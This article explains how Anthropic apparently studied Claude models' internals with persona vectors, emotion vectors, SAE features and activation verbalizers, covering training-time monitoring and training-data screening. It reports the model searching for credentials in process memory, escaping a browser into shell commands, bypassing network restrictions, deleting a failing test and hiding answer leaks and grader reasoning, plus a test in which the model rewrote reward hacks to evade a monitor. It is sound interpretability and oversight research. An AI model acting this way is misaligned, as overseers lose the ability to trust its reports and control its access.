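It is harder to tell whether the rigor vectors represent rigor. "Perfectionist" and "paranoia" describe very different characters, yet both vectors made the model think more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and rigor make it stop and think. If so, the persona vectors may have worked because they contain a general tendency to hesitate, and a vector for a very different hesitant character might have had the same effect.

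Another experiment in the same card shows how steering can mislead. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the signing credentials. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering away from the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly toward it also suppressed the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

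Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky action and disapproval of it. In some other cases, moderate steering toward such a feature increased the bad behavior and stronger steering reduced it. Comparing the rates of bad behavior when steering toward and away from a feature could miss this effect, because both rates might fall by the same amount. So the persona vectors that showed no reliable effect may still have influenced behavior, and those that showed one may have different effects at other steering strengths.

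The vectors also left much of the model's behavior unexplained. In a broader comparison of the base model with the post-trained one, Anthropic found that destructive actions had decreased modestly over post-training, which fits the rise in the rigor vectors, but cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased. The researchers had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of steering with the same feature often changed over post-training. They had more success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behavior.

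### How emotion vectors differ from persona vectors

Anthropic extracted the emotion vectors in these experiments with a method that Sofroniew and colleagues developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published five days before the Mythos Preview card. Mythos Preview needed new vectors because each model has its own activation space, and a vector from one model generally isn't meaningful in another.

For the original study, the researchers chose 171 emotion words. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 stories in all, each with a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaging from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is its mean activation minus the mean across all the emotions:

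$$\mathbf{e}_{k} = \mathbf{m}_{k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{m}_{j}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_{k}$ is the mean activation for emotion $k$, and $K$ is the number of emotions. For example, if three emotions have means (6, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 5), the overall mean is (3, 3), so the first emotion's vector is (3, −1).

The researchers then found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text, taking enough of them to account for half of the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. If neutral text in the toy example varied mainly in the second number, this step would change the vector (3, −1) to (3, 0). It would also stop French text from raising scores on the earlier toy persona vector, provided the neutral text included some French. The researchers report that their main findings also hold without this step.

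A persona vector comes from responses that the model writes in opposite characters, whereas an emotion vector comes from stories in which a fictional character has the emotion. An emotion vector therefore picks up whichever emotion matters to the text at that point, whoever has it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors do not by themselves track any one character's emotional state, including the Assistant's. So a "relaxed" reading before a destructive action doesn't show that Claude was relaxed, and the researchers stress that their results don't imply that Claude feels anything.

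The study tested emotion vectors in more detail than Anthropic reports for the persona vectors in Mythos Preview. In one test, the researchers varied only the number of milligrams in prompts about a user who had taken a painkiller. The emotion vector readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

The researchers also tested preferences by asking Sonnet 4.5 to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converting the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity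 raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the scores closely predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

This is good evidence that directions found by averaging and subtraction can affect the behavior of a full-scale Claude model, which the 2025 experiments on small open models could not show. It supports the method in general but doesn't establish that any particular persona vector is accurate.

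### Early versions and a restricted release

The results in the table come from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, including one in which the destructive behavior was more pronounced. Anthropic warns that the behaviors in this part of the card may not be representative of the final model, and believes the aggressive ones are much less frequent and severe in it. It doesn't credit the persona vectors with that improvement or report using the rigor vectors to train the final model. The experiments used steering to test explanations, not as a safeguard in the product.

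The persona vectors don't seem to have affected the decision about release either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave access to organizations that maintain important software infrastructure, for defensive cybersecurity only. Anthropic began using an early version widely inside the company on February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The persona-vector experiments used transcripts of internal coding sessions, so most of that work probably came after internal use began.

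Mythos Preview is a deployed Claude model, and Anthropic used persona vectors to study it before releasing it to outside organizations. But this was an unusual release, and it doesn't show that models available to the general public went through the same analysis. Anthropic writes that the findings in the card will inform the release of future models, without specifying which findings it will use or how.

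### Persona vectors in other system cards

Anthropic began publishing this kind of analysis of model internals shortly after the persona-vectors paper appeared. It says its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, to its knowledge, the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The table compares four system cards from the following months.

| Model | Date of card | Persona vectors | Other tools for examining internals |
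|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not among the tools in the internal audit | SAE features, logit diff amplification, vectors from contrasting prompts, steering |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not in any section title | SAE feature monitoring, comparison of snapshots, inhibition of evaluation awareness, non-assistant persona sampling |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not established | Activation verbalizers |
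| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Named, and used to explain destructive actions | SAE features, emotion vectors, steering, activation verbalizers, a probe for evaluation awareness |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 already used the same kind of subtraction, but to represent situations instead of traits. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activation at the end of a sentence such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." They wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized it was being tested.

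The researchers ran 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from the model. Without steering, it never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time its output mentioned being tested. The researchers then steered the model away from vectors related to evaluation awareness, some of them SAE features and some of them contrasts between prompts. Misbehavior rose to as much as 8 or 9% with some vectors and stayed at zero with others. Steering along ten random SAE features, as a control, produced no misbehavior. A similar control would have made the persona-vector result in Mythos Preview more convincing, but Anthropic doesn't describe one.

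Other parts of the Sonnet 4.5 card are easy to mistake for work on persona vectors. A section on "alignment-related persona traits" reports how similarly the model behaved across repeated conversations, based on its outputs, not its activations. Logit diff amplification also works on outputs. It exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token predictions to make rare new behaviors easier to find, and here it made Sonnet 4.5 blunter with users who had their facts wrong. The closest thing to a persona vector was an SAE feature that responded to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters. It became less active over post-training, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that training had inhibited such characters. Unlike a persona vector, the feature came from an auxiliary network, and the researchers interpreted it afterward.

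Readers could make a similar mistake with the phrase "non-assistant persona sampling," which appears in two section titles in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, in investigations of deception and evaluation awareness. Sampling means having a model generate text, so this is a different technique from persona vectors, although both names include "persona."

Mythos Preview may not have been the first Claude model that Anthropic examined with persona vectors, since the evidence for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is incomplete. The four cards also can't show whether Anthropic continued the practice, because it has published more since, including its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. Mythos Preview provides only one clear case, and calling persona vectors a routine part of Claude's testing would require evidence from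 several cards.

### Have newer tools displaced persona vectors?

The most likely replacement is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. It was in use before the Mythos Preview card. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

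A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close to the original as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^{2}$$

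Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the descriptions account for 70% of the variation. The finished autoencoders reached 60 to 80%.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalize them for drifting too far. The descriptions remain readable but can include invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

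The method's main advantage over persona vectors is that nobody has to name a trait in advance. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A persona vector would have been little help because no one would have thought to extract one for this idea.

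The verbalizer was also useful for Mythos Preview. In one internal coding session, an early version accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer described the model as trying to avoid suspicion, and that SAE features for manipulation were active at the same point. Readings such as "cautious" or "analytical" would be unlikely to provide that much detail about a single episode.

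Persona vectors are better suited to measuring the same thing many times. A projection is a number, so researchers can average it over transcripts more easily than they could average sentences. They can also compare it between versions of a model and test it by steering, as they did with the destructive actions. The reconstructor can also produce steering vectors by turning an edited description back into an activation, but this is still unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a half-finished poem so that the next line would end in "mouse" instead of "rabbit," the steering worked only about half the time.

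Anthropic had not replaced persona vectors with other tools by April 2026. It had used activation verbalizers on Opus 4.6, and then used both verbalizers and persona vectors on Mythos Preview, including in the same investigation of aggressive actions. But the verbalizers and SAE features had the larger role. They supplied the evidence on individual coding sessions, including the two cases in which the model covered up what it had done, while persona vectors contributed to one set of experiments.

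The card also roughly compares a verbalizer with a contrastive vector, though for evaluation awareness rather than a character trait. Anthropic computed the vector as the difference between activations on prompts that called a situation a test and on prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The resulting probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The weak agreement doesn't show which method was right, because nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test. The researchers had more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged, and chose their examples from those.

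## Are Claude's activations monitored for trait shifts during training?

Anthropic has monitored a Claude model's activations during training, but to catch alarming episodes rather than to track character traits. The monitoring, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of persona vectors and flagged individual transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. The paper *Persona Vectors* had proposed measuring whether a model as a whole was becoming, for example, more sycophantic. Each approach can miss problems that the other would catch.

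### How the monitoring worked

The monitoring covered reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces, called environments, that have rules for scoring the result. Each attempt is called an episode, and its record is the transcript. Developers worry especially about reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Each successful hack makes further hacks more likely.

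Anthropic trained its SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, using one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers listed concepts to watch for, including reward hacking, unsafe behavior, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. They found matching features with an automated pipeline that built contrastive pairs, similar texts that differ in whether the concept is present. They also added features they had noticed in earlier investigations of single transcripts.

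At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded the highest value each feature reached anywhere in each one. In symbols,

$$s_f(T) = \max_{t \in T} a_f(t), \qquad \text{flag } T \text{ if } s_f(T) \ge c_f$$

Here $a_f(t)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $t$ of transcript $T$. The cutoff $c_f$ is the 99th percentile of the same score in a calibration set of transcripts, which shows what readings to expect.

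A cutoff like this flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature even if nothing is wrong. A sample of 100,000 transcripts would therefore produce about 1,000 flags per feature, and most of the work is sorting through them. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. They filtered the rest for notable behavior and read the most concerning clusters themselves.

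Anthropic says it had never applied this kind of monitoring at this scale, and offers the results as evidence that such monitoring can help detect misalignment during training. But the card gives only a few examples and doesn't report how many transcripts the researchers sampled or what share of the flags led to a real problem, so outsiders can't tell how efficient the method was or how much it missed.

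### What it found

In one episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored and found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. In another, the model was assigned a task in a web browser but decided its tools weren't sufficient. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, which gave it much broader control. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did this.

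A careful reader could have caught both of these from the transcript alone, because it includes the commands. The remaining example makes a better case for reading activations. The model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This workaround was valid and looks sensible, but a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered it.

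Anthropic was concerned about what the model would learn from being rewarded for this. If the model internally represents the workaround as wrong, training on the episode could teach it to ignore implied restrictions, and that lesson might generalize to other situations, as in emergent misalignment. The pipeline therefore has some bearing on trait shifts, since it looks for training episodes that might cause one, whereas a persona vector would measure the shift once it had begun.

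Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated training problems that the pipeline had revealed, though it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. It doesn't say whether it mitigated these three. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document to the card, describes how the company generally responds to such findings. For a reward hack, engineers look for the cause, such as a faulty scoring rule or a loophole in the environment, and fix it. For subtler problems, they build a small test that reproduces the behavior and develop the fix against that test. They don't tune the fix against the monitor that found the problem, so the monitor can still serve as an independent check.

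### Episodes and averages

*Persona Vectors* compares models' average projections before and after fine-tuning. A developer could extend this to a long training run by giving every snapshot the same prompts and plotting the average projection for each trait. The prompts need to stay the same because the mix of training tasks changes. If a run moves from conversation to coding, average projections on the training transcripts could change even if the model's character doesn't.

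A made-up example shows how monitoring for trait shifts differs from looking for episodes. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. The readings for a trait average 1 and never exceed 3, and the cutoff for a flag is 6. In a later sample, ten tokens in one transcript have readings of 9 instead of 1. These readings are above the cutoff, but they add only 80 to a total of 1,000,000, too little to show up in the average. In another sample, every reading is 0.5 higher than at the start, so the average rises to 1.5 but no reading reaches the cutoff.

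| Sample | Average reading | Highest reading | Transcripts above the cutoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0 |
| One transcript with a brief spike | 1.00 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Every reading 0.5 higher | 1.50 | 3.5 | 0 |

A developer would need the flags to detect the spike and the average to detect the drift, which raised the average by half.

In practice, a developer could also detect some drifts by counting flags over time. About 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed a 99th-percentile cutoff, and a general drift would push more of them over it. If the transcripts' peak readings follow a bell curve and all rise by half a standard deviation, the share above the cutoff grows from 1% to about 3.4%. Counting flags would fail if the drift raised typical readings but not peak readings, or if engineers kept recalculating the cutoff from recent transcripts. Anthropic doesn't report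 using its flags this way.

### Would tracking traits have helped?

Anthropic lists several ways a model could become misaligned without leaving detectable signs in its post-training data. One is biased or unbalanced data, where each example looks harmless but the whole set teaches something unwanted. Monitoring individual episodes is badly suited to detecting this, since there may be no alarming episode to find. Measuring the model itself might detect it.

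The destructive actions of early Mythos Preview versions may be a real case of this. Monitoring during training had found loosely similar reward hacking, but Anthropic couldn't tell how that would carry over to real use, and it wasn't aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It now attributes the destructive actions mainly to accidental misgeneralization, which it wouldn't expect to see directly in training transcripts.

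Persona vectors probably would not have given a clear warning, however. When Anthropic compared the base and post-trained models, the caution vector had risen, but so had cheating and overeagerness. Someone plotting only that vector might have concluded that things were going well. Tracking the problem would have required a vector closer to it, perhaps one for recklessness or for persisting despite obstacles, and someone would have had to think of that vector in advance.

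That before-and-after comparison is the closest thing to trait tracking in the card, but two readings can't show when a change happened. Anthropic presents it as part of an investigation into destructive actions, not as a routine measurement.

### Concepts without a feature

An SAE monitor can only detect concepts that the SAE has learned to represent. In its training transcripts, for example, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos Preview seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would judge its work without writing any of that reasoning down.

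In one case, the instructions ruled out macros and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put a nonfunctional variable at the top of its program declaring that it had used none. The activation verbalizer, which translates activations into sentences, described the variable as a marker meant to mislead whatever was checking the work. In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens in that transcript.

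The researchers found SAE features for rule-breaking at the moment of the deletion, but none for awareness of a grader. They suspect the SAE was too small to learn one. If so, the monitoring pipeline couldn't have flagged this kind of reasoning directly, however strongly the model represented it. Subtracting one group of activations from another has an advantage here because it always produces a direction for the chosen concept, though not necessarily a good one. The researchers also didn't test whether the apparent reasoning about graders affected what the model did.

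### Emotional states during training

The card's section on model welfare reports the "apparent affect" of Mythos Preview during training, meaning behavior that would be associated with emotions in a human. Language models measured this by reading and rating transcripts, without using emotion vectors. They found negative affect in 3.6% of training environments, mostly where the model kept failing at a task or its reasoning got stuck in a loop. The sample came from the end of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how affect changed over training.

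Anthropic did apply emotion vectors to a smaller set of training transcripts, which showed a problem it calls answer thrashing. The model writes a different word or number from the one intended, identifies the mistake and repeats it, sometimes many times. Averaged over 40 examples, activation of the vectors for "stubborn," "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the errors continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered. The vectors for "safe," "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

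These readings show passing states, because the vectors returned to their starting level after the episode ended, whereas a trait shift would have remained. Anthropic cautions that emotion vectors mostly reflect the current context and the text the model is about to write, and are less suited to measuring lasting states.

The vectors can still show slower changes within a single long transcript. In one, a tool for running commands returned no output 847 times in a row. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. Anthropic doesn't identify this as a training transcript, but it says indicators of negative affect sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed training tasks. It refers back to the SAE pipeline for that claim, and distress was one of the concepts listed there, so the indicators were probably SAE features.

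### Reviews of the text

Anthropic also monitors training by having models read the transcripts, without access to activations. For Mythos Preview, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them, then summarized the summaries, and rated each transcript for surprising or concerning behavior. Researchers checked the results at many points during the run.

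Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, the review also flagged the model for expanding its access after being blocked. In other cases it deleted failing tests, invented missing data, or cited sources it hadn't consulted. Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

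Anthropic reports more thorough testing of this kind of monitoring than of the activation pipeline. It ran a key component of the monitor on known reward hacks and on datasets from published research on emergent misalignment. The component reliably detected all of the emergent-misalignment datasets. It also detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they emerged in training. One hack it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader model accepted it. It missed another because an inoculation prompt had told the model that the behavior was permissible.

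The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them less obvious. With a single attempt, it lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train Claude against the monitor, so the model never gets this kind of practice.

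Reading a model's text works best as a monitor if the model writes down what it is thinking, and a technical error in training gave Anthropic reason to doubt that Mythos Preview always does. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, the code that assigns rewards had access to its written reasoning. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few science and mathematics environments, and had also occurred in training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Rewarding a model based on its written reasoning could teach it to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error influenced Mythos Preview, but it is a reason to have a second monitor that doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

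### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic continued to monitor training after April 2026, but it is less clear whether that monitoring still included reading activations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section called "Offline monitoring during training and evaluations," as did the update for Mythos Preview. The shared title suggests continuity, but it would fit text-based monitoring equally well. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic used both monitoring during training and interpretability research to assess the model it released that November. The article lists the two separately and doesn't report that one was part of the other.

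The tools did change for another kind of transcript. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a newer method from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made. Evaluation awareness reached that level in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

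These percentages are closer to the persona-vectors proposal than the earlier flags were, because they measure how common a named internal state is and can be compared between models. If Anthropic applied the method to successive snapshots of one model, this would be a form of trait tracking, though without persona vectors. But the percentages compare different models, and the transcripts came from behavioral audits, in which another model tests Claude in simulated scenarios.

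In December 2026, Lindsey, a co-inventor of persona vectors, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior "as it happens in training and deployment." Lindsey argues for improving and deploying monitors that read activations, partly because models do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes it likely that Anthropic kept using activation monitoring in training or will expand it. But Lindsey is describing priorities, and Mythos Preview remains the only Claude model with a detailed public account of such monitoring in use.

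## Are persona vectors used to screen Claude's training data?

Anthropic hasn't said that it screens Claude's training data with persona vectors. For four models from 2026, it describes its filtering only in general terms such as "classification," which might or might not include persona vectors. Tests on open models suggest that the method takes little compute and catches some harmful examples that text filters miss. It is less reliable at predicting how much harm a dataset would do.

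### How projection difference works

To score a fine-tuning example for a trait, the developer has the model write its own response to the example's prompt, then measures how much further the dataset's response lies along the persona vector. The projection difference of a whole dataset is the average over its $n$ examples:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i')\right]}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

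Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the response in the dataset and $y_i'$ is the model's own response. The persona vector is $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation averaged over the tokens of a response. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the formula for a single example without dividing by the length of $\mathbf{v}$, which changes the scale but not the ranking.

Suppose the trait is sycophancy and its vector is (4, 3), as in the earlier toy example. If the dataset's response has an average activation of (6, 7) and the model's own has (4, 3), they project to 9 and 5, so the difference is 4. With two more made-up examples, the dataset looks like this:

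| Training example | Projection of the dataset's response | Projection of the model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a weak poem | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Agreement with a false claim | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A birthday toast | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Average | 8.7 | 6.7 | 2 |

The toast has the highest projection of the three, but training on it shouldn't make the model more sycophantic, because the model would have written an even more flattering one itself. A developer who looked only at the first column of numbers would remove the toast first. Using the model's own response as the baseline also cancels out whatever French adds to the projection when both responses are in French.

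The drawback is that generating the second response takes time, because a model can read an existing response in one pass but has to write a new one token by token. In a test by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 examples, projecting only the dataset's responses took 57 seconds, and computing the projection difference took 142. At those rates, a million examples would take about 39 hours instead of 16. A company could easily manage that for a fine-tuning dataset, though a model as large as Claude would need more computing power. The method wouldn't suit most pre-training data anyway, because an ordinary web page has no prompt for the model to answer.

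Kowal and colleagues also explain why the score should predict the effects of training. They start from influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. These are accurate enough to be useful but took 1,161 seconds in the same timing test. They then simplify influence functions in several ways to get projection difference. One simplification is to assume that if training shifts the activations on one prompt, it shifts them the same way on every other prompt. This is more plausible when the training data resemble the situations in which the trait would appear.

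### The test on real conversations

For each trait, the original researchers fine-tuned models on three sets of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M: those with high projection differences, those with low ones, and a random sample. Models trained on the high-scoring set showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and Anthropic reports that models trained on the low-scoring set typically showed less.

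The researchers also tested whether an ordinary text filter would have found the same conversations. They had a language model remove the samples that explicitly showed the trait, then repeated the selection on the rest. The same pattern appeared, so the vectors had detected something the filter missed.

Some of the remaining samples were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay. These activated the sycophancy vector, which makes sense because a roleplay partner tends to go along with whatever the user wants. In others, the model had answered an underspecified question. Training on these promoted hallucination, which also makes sense because the model had to supply the missing details itself. A judge looking for flattery or false statements could still reasonably pass both kinds of sample.

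Removing such samples could also leave the model with fewer examples of skills a developer may want it to learn, such as playing roles well or making a sensible guess when a question is vague. The experiment compared models trained on selected subsets, so it doesn't show how a model turns out when a developer removes the high-scoring samples and trains on everything else.

### Later tests of screening

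Kowal and colleagues directly tested removing training examples, using the same two small models as the original paper. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful half was objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical errors. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full mixture, which suggests that a small share of the data caused much of the harmful behavior.

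The projections worked best on the medical advice and the opinions, where the harmful content was close to the trait they measured. On the mathematical errors, plain projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. Projection difference did better but was less reliable than influence functions. This would be expected if the simplifying assumption about other prompts fails when the training data are very different from the test questions.

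Another test used a real post-training dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, which people wrote and annotated and which contains about 2 to 3% toxic material. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest plain projections gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of only 0.8, so the second response was unnecessary here. But this dataset was unusually easy to filter, since removing 95% of its examples didn't lower the instruction-following score.

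*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a larger test on OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also publishes its training data. After preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The tuning data consisted of 378,341 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response. The researchers built a vector for the unwanted behavior by contrasting harmful responses with harmless ones. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses aligned with that vector.

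Many of the top-ranked pairs had swapped labels, with the harmful answer accepted and the refusal rejected. The researchers removed different numbers of pairs, retrained the model each time, and compared their ranking with two alternatives.

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |
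| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | – |

*Share of harmful responses to the test prompts after retraining. Without any removal, the share was 7.63%.*

The activation vector was by far the cheapest method. It also gave the best result overall, but only after removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data. With 3,000 pairs removed, the language-model judge did better. Removal left mathematics and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged. Swapping the labels on the 30,000 pairs instead of removing them lowered the harmful share further, to 1.66%, but reduced the mathematics score from 72.5 to 68.2.

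This is good evidence that activations can be used to locate bad examples in a realistic dataset at trivial cost. However, Xiao and Aranguri found the behavior by comparing the model before and after tuning, and built the vector from the model's harmful responses. A developer screening data before training doesn't yet have those responses. Xiao and Aranguri also tested only one model family and one behavior.

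*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) examined screening before training and found a more serious limitation. The researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that were false but not openly harmful. In mathematics, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Persona-vector readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with the wrongness of the data, so they gave some warning in this setting.

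The vectors failed when the researchers taught the model the same false fact in two ways. For each of 12 recent events, they generated one dataset by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false, and another by describing a world in which the false outcome had really happened. They deleted these prompts before training, leaving only questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the first dataset caused more misalignment. Both datasets scored higher on the persona vectors than matched true answers did, especially for hallucination, but the scores didn't show which would cause more misalignment.

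According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the difference depends on whether training changes what the model internally represents as true. A model that asserts a claim while representing it as false becomes more misaligned than one that has come to represent it as true. Projecting the data through the untrained model doesn't show which will happen. The researchers used the true answers as their baseline instead of the model's own responses, so they didn't test projection difference exactly.

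Text filters did worse on the same data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A developer who wanted to catch falsehoods that look harmless would have reason to add persona vectors to such filters, but would still need to test the model after training.

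### What Anthropic says about Claude's data

According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic writes that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification." Deduplication removes repeated copies, and classification sorts data into categories, for instance to decide what to keep.

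The word "classification" is too general to show whether Anthropic uses persona vectors. It covers both discarding every example whose projection difference exceeds a cutoff and discarding spam with a program that reads only the text. A reader who knew nothing about persona vectors would probably assume something like the spam filter. The word "including" means that Anthropic may also use methods it doesn't name.

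Later descriptions use the same sentence. It appears in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, and in the Claude Opus 4.7 entry in an unofficial copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Because the wording is standard, it might well stay the same even if Anthropic added a new kind of classifier.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European market, gives more detail about where the data came from. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text, preference data for reinforcement learning, and chats from users who allow Anthropic to use them. This kind of screening could work on some of that data, because the chats resemble LMSYS-Chat-1M and Xiao and Aranguri's method could be applied to preference pairs.

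According to the summary, Anthropic removes illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking." Scoring could involve activations, but the stated purpose is to remove illegal material, and a sycophantic response isn't illegal. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in an optional field for other information about data processing. None of these descriptions mentions persona vectors, projection difference or any other filter based on activations.

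Anthropic read activations on some of Mythos Preview's training data when it monitored the reinforcement-learning transcripts described earlier. But it used SAE features on a sample of transcripts, and it doesn't describe this monitoring as a filter for choosing which episodes the model would learn from.

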